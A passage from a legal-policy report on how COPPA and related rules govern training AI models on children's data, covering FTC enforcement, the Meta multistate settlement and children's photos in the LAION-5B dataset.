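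This arrangement favours large companies. A corporation that runs both a children's service and an AI laboratory can train models without disclosing any data. A small app maker would probably have to hire a laboratory, and it is unclear whether that laboratory would count as a third party if it returned the model and deleted the data. The Rule exempts contractors who support a service's "internal operations", but the activities listed under that term include personalising content and analysing how the service works, not training models.

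For a company training its own model, the amended Rule's main limit is on how long it can keep children's data. The Rule bans keeping the data indefinitely, which the government had already accused Amazon of doing with Alexa recordings. The FTC refused to make exceptions for games that preserve players' scores or for products with lifetime subscriptions, but it set no maximum period. A company would have to defend the period it chose as reasonably necessary, which would probably be easy for two years and harder for ten.

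### Biometrics, viewing habits and schools

The amended Rule adds biometric identifiers, such as fingerprints, voiceprints and facial templates, to the definition of personal information. Industry groups wanted the definition to cover these identifiers only when a company actually uses them to recognise someone. The FTC kept the broader test, which covers identifiers that "can be used" for recognition, partly because the narrower one would let companies stockpile sensitive data for later use.

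The draft had also covered all "data derived from voice data, gait data, or facial data", which could have included many of the intermediate numbers that engineers compute when they prepare recordings for training. The FTC dropped this wording because some such data can't identify anyone. A company that converts a child's recording to numbers and deletes the audio must therefore check whether the numbers could be used to recognize the same child in another recording. If so, they are personal information. Otherwise, the company can keep them without consent, provided it doesn't link them to the child's account.

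The Rule is looser for recommendation systems. A children's service may collect a persistent identifier, such as a number in a cookie, without parental consent if it uses the identifier only for internal operations, which include personalising content. A group of state attorneys general asked the FTC to exclude personalisation based on what children search for, buy and watch. The FTC declined, but it required companies to disclose in their online notices which internal operations they use identifiers for. A children's video app may therefore be able to train a recommendation model on some viewing data without parental consent. It is unclear how much data it could use, because the exception doesn't allow the company to collect other personal information or build a profile of a specific child for other purposes.

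The FTC left schools out of the amendments to avoid a conflict with the Department of Education, which was planning to change its own rules on student records. The FTC's older guidance still limits schools to giving consent for educational purposes, so a school apparently could not give the new separate consent for a software supplier to send pupils' work to an AI developer for training.

### The 2026 policy on age checks

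During the rulemaking, Google asked the FTC to let companies estimate a user's age from a selfie without parental consent. The agency refused, because a photograph of a child is personal information. To find out whether a user was a child, companies might therefore have to collect data that they could lawfully collect from a child only with a parent's permission. According to Cooley's *FTC Issues COPPA Enforcement Discretion Policy to Incentivize Use of Age Verification* (2026), the FTC's leaders acknowledged this tension at a workshop on age verification in January 2026.

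On 25 February 2026 the FTC announced that it would not enforce the COPPA Rule against companies that collect, use or disclose personal information solely to determine a user's age. The policy covers general-audience services and those that attract children but are not mainly aimed at them. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Issues COPPA Policy Statement on Age Verification*, a company must give clear notice, use a reasonably accurate method, secure the data, ensure that outside suppliers protect it, use it only for the age check, and keep it no longer than the check requires. The company must also comply with the COPPA Rule "in every other respect", according to Davis Polk's *FTC Prioritizes COPPA Enforcement*.

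These conditions rule out training a general-purpose model on the selfies, and probably also using the selfies to improve the age checker. A company that uses one child's photograph to make better guesses about other people is no longer collecting it solely to determine that child's age, and it would have to keep the photograph after the check. Developers of age checkers will need training images from elsewhere, with valid consent.

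The policy also gives a chatbot company a reason to hesitate before checking ages, because its duties begin once it knows which users are under 13. Suppose a company checks 10 million users and finds that 1% are under 13. It then has actual knowledge of 100,000 children, and it can't keep collecting their conversations, or train on them, without their parents' consent. The policy removes the legal risk of checking but not these duties, which is one reason regulators who want children's data kept out of training may have to require age checks.

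The policy does not change the Rule, and the FTC can withdraw it. Because it describes only how the FTC will use its own discretion, a state attorney general could apparently still sue under COPPA over the same age check.

### Disney, Apitor and Sendit

The FTC announced three children's privacy cases in September 2025, and none of them has produced a known order to delete a model.

YouTube requires uploaders to label videos made for children so that it limits the data it collects from viewers. The FTC alleged that Disney had allowed YouTube to collect data from children watching Disney's videos without notifying their parents or getting their consent. Disney agreed to pay $10 million, and a judge approved the order in December 2025. According to the Justice Department, the order also bars Disney from operating on YouTube in a way that violates COPPA and requires it to set up a compliance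 programme. For ten years, Disney must review each video it publishes there and decide whether it needs the label. Ferguson, Holyoak and Meador (2025), the FTC's commissioners, acknowledged that this would be a burden. They said Disney could phase out the reviews if YouTube adopted, and Disney used, age assurance technology that could ensure compliance with COPPA.

Neither account mentions deleting data or models. YouTube collected the data in this case, so an order against Disney would have been an awkward way to get any model trained on it deleted.

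Apitor, a Chinese company, makes toy robots that children program through a free app. Alston & Bird (2025) reports the allegation that third-party software in the Android version collected children's locations without notifying parents or getting their consent. A judge signed the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025) on 29 September. It imposes a $500,000 penalty but suspends payment based on Apitor's sworn financial statement. Apitor had 60 days to delete the personal information of the Android app's users unless it notified their parents and got their consent. It also had to report under oath how many parents it had notified, and how many had agreed, refused or not replied.

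The Apitor order contains no clause on models or algorithms, and it doesn't require Apitor to ask the recipient of the location data to delete it. Reed Smith's *It's All About the Kids* describes that recipient as a third party in China. If the recipient trained a model on the data, the order would not cover the model unless the recipient was acting together with Apitor. This is a serious weakness for AI cases, because an app maker that passes on children's data may not be the company that trains on it.

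The third case is against Iconic Hearts, which runs Sendit, an anonymous messaging app. The FTC accuses it of collecting children's data unlawfully, sending users messages from fake people, and tricking them into buying subscriptions by promising to reveal who had sent the messages. The FTC also sued the company's chief executive. Brandenburg and Vandris (2026) conclude in *What Recent FTC Enforcement Actions Reveal About COPPA Risks* that companies should examine whether they have actual knowledge of users under 13. As of May 2026, the FTC's list of children's privacy cases showed no settlement with Iconic Hearts, and there seems to have been none since.

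| Case | Penalty | Data deletion | Model deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disney, 2025 | $10 million | None announced | None announced |
| Apitor, 2025 | $500,000, suspended | Within 60 days, unless parents consent | None |
| Iconic Hearts, sued 2025 | None yet | None yet | None yet |
| Illuminate, 2026 | None | Data it does not need, within 90 days | None |
| TikTok, 2026 | $300 million, plus $100 million if a court ends the 2019 order | None announced | None announced |

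The FTC last obtained model deletion in a case involving children's data in 2023, from Edmodo and Ring. Some of the later cases would have been poor candidates for it, since Illuminate had collected its data lawfully and Disney did not do the collecting itself. Apitor is the closest comparison with Kurbo and Edmodo. All three companies allegedly collected children's data without valid parental consent, and none of the complaints seems to have alleged that the company had trained a model. The government still required model deletion from Kurbo in 2022 and Edmodo in 2023, but not from Apitor in 2025. TikTok would have been the strongest candidate, because it certainly had models that learned from users' behaviour.

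The FTC does not appear to have renounced model deletion, and a toy maker may have had nothing worth deleting. But a developer reading these settlements could reasonably conclude that the current FTC no longer routinely includes the remedy.

### What the FTC has done about AI companies

The FTC has questioned AI companies about children but has so far not accused any of violating COPPA. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies that offer chatbots as companions, including OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Character.AI's developer, to explain how they protect minors. Its questions included how they enforce their age limits and what they do with personal information from users' conversations. The agency issued the orders under its power to study an industry, which it can use without suspecting anyone of breaking the law.

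A more adversarial inquiry followed in 2026. In October, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios. The investigation relies on the FTC's general power over unfair and deceptive practices.

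There appears to have been no COPPA case against the developer of a generative model. Such a case would be difficult to bring because COPPA has limited reach over scraped material and general-audience chatbots. A case over a chatbot inside a toy or a children's app would be easier to bring, because the company that makes the product can't claim to be serving adults.

The FTC's general powers avoid these obstacles, and the agency seems to be moving towards using them. Loeb & Loeb reports that FTC officials said that in children's cases they ask whether a service's design harms children, what causes the harm, and whether the FTC can address the cause. A company that promised not to train on children's conversations and then did so would be an obvious target for a deception charge like the one against Everalbum.

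### Bills in Congress

COPPA 2.0, a bill that would protect everyone under 17, stalled in the House and does not appear to have become law since. Under the current Rule, developers do not need parental consent to train on a 14-year-old's conversations, so raising the age limit would affect far more chatbot users than the 2025 amendments did. But a higher age limit alone would not require companies to get separate consent to train their own models.

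The House passed a different bill, the Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act, on 29 June 2026, according to Loeb & Loeb. It incorporates a version of the Kids Online Safety Act, a long-running proposal that would require protective default settings for minors and restrict the sharing of their personal information. Three bills specifically about children and chatbots, the SAFE BOTs Act, the GUARD Act and the Youth AI Privacy Act, had made no significant progress.

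Another bill, the SECURE Data Act, would create a national privacy law and override related state laws, possibly including some that states have passed while Congress has failed to act. Loeb & Loeb thinks the bill is unlikely to pass.

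## Meta and the US states, 2023 to 2026: a demand to delete models, settled

The FTC has not brought a COPPA case over a generative model, but a group of states came close to taking one to trial. On 24 October 2023, 33 states sued Meta in federal court in northern California over Facebook and Instagram. Four later dropped out, leaving 29. Most of the lawsuit concerned teenagers. The states alleged that Meta had designed features it knew harmed young users and had misled the public about the harm. They also accused Meta of collecting data from under-13s without their parents' consent, and later alleged that it had trained AI models on that data. They wanted Meta to delete the data and the models.

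Meta and the states settled on 26 August 2026, in the second week of the trial, for up to $17.1 billion. The settlement appears to let Meta keep every model it had already trained. It also lets Meta keep some data from children under 13 to build a model that detects users under 13.

### How AI training became part of the case

The 2023 complaint contained little about AI. According to Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 29 June 2026), one paragraph alleged that Meta collected personal data to train its recommendation algorithms. Another, hundreds of paragraphs later, alleged that Meta collected and used the information of children under 13 in breach of COPPA. The states connected the two allegations during discovery, the pretrial stage when each side must answer the other's questions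 and hand over documents.

In January 2025 the states asked for testimony about Meta's use of data from children and teenagers to train models. In February they asked whether Meta checks if it has used a user's data in a model once it suspects that the user is under 13. In October they set out their full claim in writing, alleging that Meta kept using the information of users it had determined were probably under 13 "to train its machine learning and generative AI models ...".

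MLex's *US state attorneys move for judgment on COPPA claims against Meta* (2026) reports that the states then asked the judge to decide parts of the COPPA claim in their favour without a trial, including the part about AI. *States seek early ruling against Meta over use of children's data* (Dinzeo, 2026) reports that Meta filed a rival motion asking her to dismiss the whole case. Meta also objected that the AI claim came too late because the complaint had not specifically made it. Gonzalez Rogers rejected this objection, holding that a complaint need not set out every legal theory and that the states' questions had given Meta enough warning.

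Kurbo and Edmodo had agreed to delete any models they had built from children's data, although the government had never alleged that they had built one. The states instead began with an ordinary claim about collecting data, then used Meta's own witnesses and documents to find out where the data had gone. Other regulators could do the same, but it took the states two years and a lawsuit that Meta was willing to fight.

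### What the judge decided in June 2026

Most of the COPPA questions were still open after the ruling.

| Question | Meta's position | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Did Meta notify parents and get their consent? | It had no duty to, because it did not know of any users under 13 | No, it did not |
| Are Facebook and Instagram partly directed to children? | No, they serve a general audience | For trial |
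| Did Meta actually know that it had users under 13? | No, it only had suspicions | For trial |
| Can COPPA cover data that a company collected before it learned the user's age? | No | Yes |
| Did Meta train AI on data from accounts it had flagged as under-13? | No | For trial |
| Can states claim a company's profits under COPPA? | No | Yes, with the amount for trial |

Gonzalez Rogers decided only that Meta had not done what COPPA requires of the companies it covers. She left for trial whether COPPA applied to Meta at all, so headlines that called Meta "liable" went too far. Meta had formally denied failing to meet the requirements, but its denials gave a reason for not acting. It said, for example, that it had not sought consent from the parents of under-13s "whom Meta does not know exist". Gonzalez Rogers replied that this explained why Meta had not complied, not whether it had.

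The California Attorney General's *Ahead of Meta Trial, Attorney General Bonta Secures Critical Win* (2026) announced that the judge agreed Meta's handling of parental consent did not satisfy COPPA. This is accurate but omits the unresolved question of whether Meta needed consent.

### What Meta knew about its youngest users

COPPA would apply to Meta if its apps were partly directed to children, or if Meta actually knew it had users under 13. To show that the apps were partly directed to children, the states relied in part on an internal document noting that Facebook already had about 5 million monthly web visitors under 13 in the United States, and that its rival Google+ was far behind. Meta pointed to its minimum age of 13 and to figures showing that most of its users are adults.

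The dispute over what Meta knew centered on a process the company calls checkpointing. When Meta has evidence that a user may be under 13, it disables the account. The user then has 30 days to prove that they are old enough, and if they don't, Meta schedules the account for deletion. The states argued that Meta had actual knowledge before that deadline in at least two situations: when users changed their birth date to one that made them under 13, and when human reviewers judged from an account's photographs that it belonged to a child. A Meta employee had described the first as "explicit knowledge of U13" (under-13s). The states made the same argument about disabled accounts that nobody had successfully appealed.

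Meta replied that all of this was suspicion. An employee had reported that about 70% of the accounts changed to an under-13 birth date seemed to be involved in fraud, and that their owners made the change to get Meta to delete the evidence. Meta had told reviewers to disable an account if they were unsure. Attackers had also got Meta to disable other people's accounts. Gonzalez Rogers observed that Meta did not claim every such account belonged to an adult, but she left the dispute for trial.

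The states' last argument was that Meta had deliberately avoided learning which users were under 13. Such wilful blindness counts as knowledge. Users can link their Facebook and Instagram accounts, and Meta can predict which other accounts belong to the same person. The states said Meta chose not to act on accounts connected to ones it had already disabled as underage. In a 2020 memo, an employee wrote that Meta had lowered the priority of this work because knowing about under-13s put COPPA compliance at risk, which "incentivizes not knowing". According to the memo, it was hard to defend using predicted matches for advertising without also using them to check ages. Meta answered that parents sometimes link accounts with their teenagers, and that its predictions are often wrong about individual users.

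The 2020 memo is rare evidence that people inside a company had noticed that COPPA gives companies an incentive not to look for children. The trial mattered because their discomfort did not prove that Meta was wilfully blind.

### Using data collected before the company knew

For AI developers, the most important part of the ruling concerns data that a company already holds when it learns that a user is a child. COPPA applies to a general-audience service that "has actual knowledge that it is collecting" a child's information. Meta argued that this covered only future collection, so if it learned in June that a user was 11, COPPA did not restrict how it used posts it had collected in January.

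Gonzalez Rogers called this reading "untenable". The FTC's Rule covers a company that knows it is "collecting or maintaining" a child's information, and Meta argued that the FTC had no power to add "maintaining". She did not need to decide whether it did, because the statute itself requires consent for the "collection, use, or disclosure" of a child's information. She also reasoned from common sense that a company usually has to collect some data about a user before it can tell how old they are, so Meta's reading would give the knowledge requirement almost no effect.

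Suppose a ten-year-old joins Instagram in January with a false birth date, and Meta trains a model on her posts in March. On 1 June she corrects her birth date. Meta disables the account and waits 30 days for proof of age. It then keeps the data for another 45 days, which it described as standard practice, and takes a further 90 days to delete it permanently. The posts could survive until mid-November. In the past, Meta sometimes kept such data for as long as a year instead of 45 days, which would have extended the process to about 16 months.

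If Meta trained a second model on the girl's posts in August, and a jury agreed that Meta knew her age by then, Meta would have used a child's information without consent. The March model is a harder case, because Meta did not know her age then, unless the states could show that Instagram was directed to children or that Meta had been wilfully blind. Gonzalez Rogers did not say whether running that model after June counts as using her information. A demand to delete models would have forced a court to decide this. The government's wording in the Kurbo order, "developed in whole or in part", would require Meta to delete both models.

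The states and Meta still disputed whether the company trained models like the August one. A witness speaking for Meta confirmed that it used all user data to train machine learning models. Other testimony from the company suggested that it probably used data from disabled accounts before deleting it. Meta answered that it marks such data as not intended for business purposes and so does not train on it. Gonzalez Rogers thought the states had enough evidence for a trial, but not enough to win without one.

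The ruling narrows one of the gaps in COPPA. A company that trains on conversations from a general-audience chatbot can still use messages from children it has not identified. But once it learns that a particular user is 11, it can't defend further training by saying that it collected the messages before it knew. Other courts don't have to follow a ruling by one federal trial judge, and no appeals court will review this one because the parties settled. It is still the clearest judicial statement so far on training AI with data from users a company later learned were children.

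### Profits, and whether a court could have ordered deletion

The states also asked for disgorgement, which in this ruling means giving up profits, not models. Meta said COPPA did not permit it. Gonzalez Rogers disagreed, because COPPA lets states seek damages, restitution and any "other relief as the court may consider to be appropriate". She relied on a 1946 Supreme Court case, *Porter v. Warner Holding*, to hold that a federal court keeps its full power to grant equitable relief unless Congress has clearly restricted it.

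The same reasoning would probably help a state that asked for model deletion. The FTC is in a weaker position in court because *AMG* narrowed Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, while COPPA's provision for states has no such limit. If a court ever orders a company to delete a model after a trial, it seems more likely to do so in a state case under COPPA than in an FTC case. The court would still have to weigh the hardship to the company against the harm, as Wilf-Townsend argues.

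An order to give up profits is also much harder to work out than an order to delete models, because the states had to offer a reasonable approximation of what Meta had earned from the alleged violations. For the claims about teenagers, their expert Carl Saba calculated the advertising profits from users who had averaged more than a given number of hours a day on the apps while they were teenagers. That method doesn't work for training data, because a child's posts can make a model slightly better at choosing advertisements for everyone. The states cited an internal Meta document on models that included the line "increasing model training data drives value", but that gives no amount. The direct way to find one would be to train a second model without the children's data and compare the revenue, and only Meta had the data to do that. Gonzalez Rogers left the amount for trial.

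Meta also wanted a four-year time limit on the COPPA claims. The judge found no sign that Congress had intended one for state governments enforcing public rights, so the states could rely on conduct going back to 2012. This would matter for AI cases, because companies may keep using a model, or successors built from it, for years before a regulator finds out what was in the training data.

### The August 2026 settlement

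The trial opened on 18 August with four of the 29 states: California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey. AP reported that they wanted changes to the apps and a penalty that could in theory reach $1.4 trillion. Eight days later, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion. Florida and New Mexico did not join.

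Meta will pay up to $17.1 billion over ten years, according to the South Dakota Attorney General's *Attorney General Jackley Announces SD to Receive Minimum $52 Million* (2026). According to IAPP's *Meta, US attorneys general reach multibillion-dollar settlement*, Meta says about 30% of the money, roughly $5.3 billion, depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar limits for teenagers and paying matching sums. Meta must therefore pay about $12 billion whatever its rivals do. Similarly, South Dakota's guaranteed minimum is about 72% of the most it could receive.

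If the 5 million under-13 visitors in Facebook's old document is the right number to use, the $12 billion settlement comes to about $2,400 per child, compared with about $81 in the Kurbo case. This overstates the settlement as a COPPA remedy, because most of the case was about teenagers and addictive design. The published accounts do not divide the money between the claims.

The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the main changes to the apps. By default, users under 18 are limited to two hours a day and have no access between midnight and 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift these limits. Users under 18 can also choose a feed without personalised recommendations. Meta must take robust measures to detect users under 18 and to identify and remove those under 13. An independent auditor will have wide access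 to information, report regularly, and be able to take concerns to the attorneys general.

The announcements described the deal as awaiting court approval, but Gonzalez Rogers signed it the same day, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026). Judge Wu was much more sceptical of TikTok's request a few weeks later, but he was asked to release a company from an order, while Gonzalez Rogers was asked to impose one after overseeing the case for years. She also had a list of what Meta had agreed to do, in the state attorneys general and Meta's *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026). Wu said the Justice Department had not given him such a list.

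### Keeping children's data to detect children

Sections II.A.6 and II.A.8 of the settlement deal with under-13s. Suppose that Meta concludes that an Instagram account belongs to an 11-year-old. The terms then work roughly as follows:

1. Meta must remove the child from the platform.
2. It may keep data from the account to train a model that detects other users under 13.
3. It may not use that data to serve advertisements or for algorithmic optimisation, which would include improving the feed.
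4. The settling states give up the child-privacy claims they could otherwise bring over the data that the detection model needs.

ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age-assurance architecture* explains how the last step supports the others. Meta has one year to develop, train and initially test a prototype, but is obliged to do so only if the states release their claims. The release covers only Meta and certain other parties named in the agreement. The settlement also sets numerical accuracy limits for age assurance and a deletion rule with defined bounds.

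The June ruling shows why Meta would want a release. Gonzalez Rogers had written that, under the FTC's Rule, once Meta discovers that a user is a child, it "cannot keep or use their personal information" without a parent's consent. Training a detector on accounts that Meta has identified as children's uses that information. Without a release, stronger evidence that the training examples came from children would also strengthen the case against Meta for using them. Negotiations had been going on for more than two years, so the ruling did not necessarily prompt the term.

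The release does not bind the FTC. The agency's February 2026 policy on age checks, on which the arrangement also depends, probably doesn't cover keeping one child's posts to recognise other children. The FTC may well decide not to pursue Meta for work that 47 states have asked the company to do, but it has not promised this. Parents can't sue under COPPA, and their attorneys general have given up the related claims, so in most states a parent would struggle to use COPPA to stop Meta from keeping their child's data for this purpose.

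### Does a detector need children's data?

A model probably couldn't learn to detect under-13s' accounts well from adults' accounts alone. Testing it also requires accounts that Meta knows belong to children. If the model flags 900 of 1,000 such accounts, it misses one in ten. Without them, neither Meta nor the auditor could measure how many children the model misses, and the settlement's accuracy limits would mean little.

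Meta could instead use data from children whose parents agree. The same settlement takes this approach for outside research. Meta has said it will share "consented user data" with a new foundation that studies teenagers' wellbeing. But children whose parents volunteer them for a study would differ from children who lie about their age and hide their accounts from their parents. A model trained only on the first group might miss many of the second. Consented data would be more useful for checking the model than for training it, and Meta could collect it for that purpose.

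Meta's evidence about fraud also raises doubts about the data it would keep. If 70% of the accounts that changed their birth date to under 13 really belonged to fraudsters, most of these examples would be mislabelled, and a model trained on them would learn largely to recognise fraud. Meta would have to confirm ages before using the accounts, for example by asking for identification or contacting parents, and so would collect more personal information about the people in the training set. Unless Meta overstated the problem in court, keeping the accounts it already disables will not be enough to build a useful detector.

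The purpose limit is easier to check than most of the restrictions in earlier cases. In court, Meta said that a label had kept disabled accounts out of its training data, and the states doubted that it had worked. Under the settlement, Meta can hold the children's data in a separate store, and an auditor can ask which systems have read from it. The Alexa order required Amazon not to train on deleted recordings but appointed no outsider to check. However, limiting how Meta uses the children's data does not necessarily limit how it uses the finished detector trained on that data, and a model that estimates how young someone seems would have obvious commercial uses.

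Civil liberties groups object to the detection itself. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, welcomed the tools for families but warned that the settlement would subject every user to "invasive age assurance", according to Fortune (2026). The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) also argues that Meta will have to collect more data from people of all ages, and adds that states could use that data in unrelated criminal investigations. A model has to examine every user to find the children, and in that sense the settlement protects some children's privacy by reducing everyone else's.

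### Did the states trade away model deletion?

Neither the joint motion's summary of the settlement nor California's account mentions AI training or existing models. The detection terms restrict future use of data from accounts that Meta identifies as belonging to under-13s. They don't appear to require Meta to delete, retrain or examine any model it has already built. The joint motion also describes the settlement as fully resolving the COPPA claims in the complaint, which would include the claim about generative models. The result is closer to the Alexa order than to the Kurbo order, since Meta keeps its existing models and accepts limits on new uses of the data.

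The states had a claim that a federal judge thought fit for trial, but they settled for money, design changes and an auditor. They may have given up their demand for deletion in exchange. EPIC, which called the settlement the product of years of pressure, said "more will be needed" to address the data practices underlying the harm. In *Meta settlement reaches the features, not the engine*, the Center for Digital Democracy welcomed the limits on teenagers' use, but argued that protections won from one company at a time can't keep pace with new systems. It wants rules on what such systems may do to young people, as well as on data.

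The need to detect children explains only part of the outcome. It is a good reason to let Meta keep a limited store of children's data for that purpose, but not to let it keep a recommendation system or language model trained on data from children it had already identified. The states could have let Meta build the detector and still required it to remove that data from its other models.

The states may not have given up much, though. They would have had to prove that Meta knew which users were under 13, or that its apps were partly directed to children, and then that data from those users entered particular training runs despite Meta's label. Even then, under-13s probably supplied a small share of the platform's data, since most users are adults by Meta's figures. A judge might have thought it disproportionate to delete a very large model, and Meta would almost certainly have appealed an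 order to do so. Deletion might also have been incomplete, since Meta has published the weights of several of its Llama language models. If the disputed data had gone into one of those, other people would still have copies.

The states could have asked Meta for something less drastic, such as a sworn statement that it had checked each model in use for data from accounts it had disabled as underage, and that it would leave this data out the next time it trained each model from scratch. This would have cost Meta far less than deletion, and the auditor could have checked whether Meta left the data out. The statement would also have answered the states' February 2025 question about whether Meta traces a suspected child's data into its models. But such a statement might have been hard to get in a settlement negotiated mainly over screen time and teenagers' mental health.

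Clay Calvert of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, points out in *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (2026) that neither side gets everything it wants from a settlement and that advocacy groups are rarely satisfied. Meta maintained that its conduct had been lawful and said the new protections would be truly effective only if TikTok and YouTube adopted them too. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, called the multistate deal weaker than what his state had won, Fortune reported. Earlier in August, New Mexico had obtained a judgment of nearly $1 billion against Meta in a related case.

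Thousands of lawsuits by individuals and school districts continue, according to EPIC. These plaintiffs can't enforce COPPA, so their cases are unlikely to decide whether a company must delete a model trained on data from children it had identified. The FTC or a state that did not settle could still raise that question against Meta.

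## LAION-5B: children's photos in a scraped image dataset

Meta could look for children in its training data because they had accounts. But developers of image generators took many of their training pictures from the open web, and the children in those pictures had never used the developer's product. The best-documented source of such pictures is LAION-5B, a dataset that the German nonprofit LAION released in 2022. No regulator appears to have ordered LAION to remove children from the dataset, but it removed some voluntarily, so the case is a good test of what deletion achieves after others have copied the data and trained models on it.

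### How LAION built the dataset

LAION-5B is a list of 5.85 billion image addresses, each with a caption. LAION took the addresses and captions from Common Crawl, a nonprofit's archive of much of the web. Most captions are alt text, the description that a web page supplies for people who can't see the picture. LAION then used CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a text matches a picture, to remove poor matches (*LAION-5B*, 2022). To train on the dataset, a developer downloads each picture from its original website.

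LAION stresses that it publishes only links, not images, but the dataset also contains captions, which can name a child. LAION also had to download pictures to score them, and a photographer sued it over one of those downloads. heise online's *Laion versus stock photographer* reports that he lost the first round. According to Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V*, an appeal court ruled in December 2025 and the case is now before Germany's Federal Court of Justice. The case concerns copyright, which normally belongs to whoever took the picture, so a parent who took a family snapshot could bring a similar claim, but the child in it generally could not.

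The best-known model built on LAION-5B is Stable Diffusion 1.5, which Runway created with funding from Stability AI. Runway started from an earlier version's weights and trained them for another 595,000 steps on a LAION subset, according to Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*. Midjourney also used LAION-5B. Google trained the first version of its Imagen generator on a related dataset, LAION-400M, but its developers found troubling images in the data and decided not to release the model publicly, according to a Forbes article in the AI Incident Database.

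### What Human Rights Watch found

In June 2024 Human Rights Watch (2024) reported finding 170 photos of children from at least ten Brazilian states in LAION-5B. In July, Human Rights Watch's *Australia* (2024) reported another 190 photos of children, which together covered every Australian state and territory. By September the organisation had counted 358 Brazilian and 362 Australian children.

Human Rights Watch had reviewed less than 0.0001% of the dataset, or fewer than 5,850 entries, so the 360 photos it found would make up more than 6% of what it reviewed. That can't be the rate for the whole dataset, since it would imply more than 350 million photos of children from two countries. The group must have searched for children rather than sampled at random, but its announcements do not describe the method. The photos prove that identifiable children are in the dataset, but they give no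 basis for estimating how many.

Much of the identifying information was in the captions. One photo showed two boys in front of a mural, and its caption gave their full names, their ages (three and four) and the name of their preschool in Perth. None of this information seemed to be anywhere else on the internet. Another photo showed a two-year-old girl touching her newborn sister's fingers, and its caption and embedded data gave both girls' names and the exact location of the hospital.

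Schools and hired photographers had posted some of the pictures, and families or children had posted others on personal blogs. Many could not be found through an online search. One came from a YouTube video that its creator had set to "unlisted", which keeps it out of YouTube's search results.

LAION confirmed that the photos were in the dataset and agreed to remove them. It later said that Human Rights Watch had sent it 399 links, that only some of them led to private information, and that it had removed them all as a precaution. It also told families to take the pictures off the web. This helps with future downloads, because developers can't fetch a picture that is no longer there. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) tested 12.8 million links from CommonPool, a similar dataset from 2023, and found that 21.4% had stopped working within about two years.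 But taking a photo down does nothing about copies that developers have already made, and few parents would know that they needed to act.

LAION disputed that models trained on its dataset could reproduce personal data exactly, but earlier research that Hong and colleagues cite contradicts this as a general claim. Researchers extracted more than a thousand training images from several image generators, and Stable Diffusion sometimes produced a near-copy when given the original caption. A family photo that appears once among billions is probably much less likely to be reproduced than one that appears many times. Human Rights Watch also argues that training on photos of real children helps a model make convincing fakes of any child, including sexual ones. This objection applies even if the model never copies a photo.

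### Abuse images and the cleaned dataset

In December 2023, before Human Rights Watch found children's photos in LAION-5B, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported that the dataset included links to many hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse. David Thiel worked at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group on online abuse. He and his colleagues compared digital fingerprints of the images, called hashes, with databases that child protection organisations maintain, so they did not have to view the material. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed matches where it could.

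LAION withdrew the dataset as soon as it learned of the report. On 30 August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion entries. LAION (2024) explains that it compared its own fingerprints of the images with some 16 million from the Canadian centre and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, and with others from Thiel. It then removed 2,236 links. At most, that many could have led to known abuse images, and many of the links were probably dead. As a precaution, LAION also removed tens of millions of entries that its filters rated as likely to be explicit.

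Anyone with an old copy can compare it with the new list and delete the entries that no longer appear. This doesn't reveal which links were illegal, because the lists differ by tens of millions of mostly harmless entries. LAION urged laboratories to update their copies this way but could not force them to.

Fingerprints can be used to find abuse images in a dataset because child protection organisations have already identified many of them. Nobody keeps a list of fingerprints of ordinary children's photos, so LAION could remove only those that Human Rights Watch had found by looking through the dataset. Human Rights Watch's *720 Australian and Brazilian Children Better Protected from AI Misuse* (2024) argues that the removal proves children's data can be taken out of training datasets, but it proves this only for children whose photos somebody has already found. People outside a company can't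 search its private datasets for such photos.

### Why COPPA mostly does not apply

COPPA covers only what a service collects online *from* a child, and the boys in Perth gave nothing online. An adult presumably wrote the caption and posted the photo, LAION copied the caption and the photo's web address, and developers downloaded the photo. COPPA would not cover any of this even if every organisation involved were an American company that knew the boys' ages.

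A photo that a child posted herself is a harder case. Suppose an 11-year-old uploads a selfie to a children's crafts website that displays it publicly. The website needs her parent's consent to collect the photo and to publish it. A company that scrapes the page apparently neither collects the photo from the child nor has the website collect it on the company's behalf. On that reading, the company that trained on the photo could not be liable, though the website could be.

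Hong and colleagues looked for such cases in their sample of CommonPool. They found 315 entries from websites in COPPA safe harbour schemes, which are industry programmes that certify compliance with the Rule. Fourteen showed a child's face, or roughly 14,000 when scaled up to the full 12.8 billion entries. But neither the researchers nor a developer could tell whether the child or an adult had supplied the photo.

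COPPA's limit to information collected from children follows from what Congress wanted the law to do. FTC staff describe its main goal as putting parents in control of what websites collect from their young children. A parent who posts a picture has already made a choice, and a ban on collecting any information about children would also apply to local newspapers and grandparents' blogs. But a parent who shares a birthday photo with friends has not agreed to its use in training an image generator. A rule against scraping children's photos for AI training would prohibit that use without affecting newspapers.

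### What the GDPR and newer laws cover

The GDPR does cover photos that somebody else posted. LAION's privacy policy gives an address in Hamburg, and an organisation established in the EU must follow the GDPR wherever the people in its data live. The Brazilian and Australian children therefore have rights against LAION under European law, including the right to ask it to erase their data.

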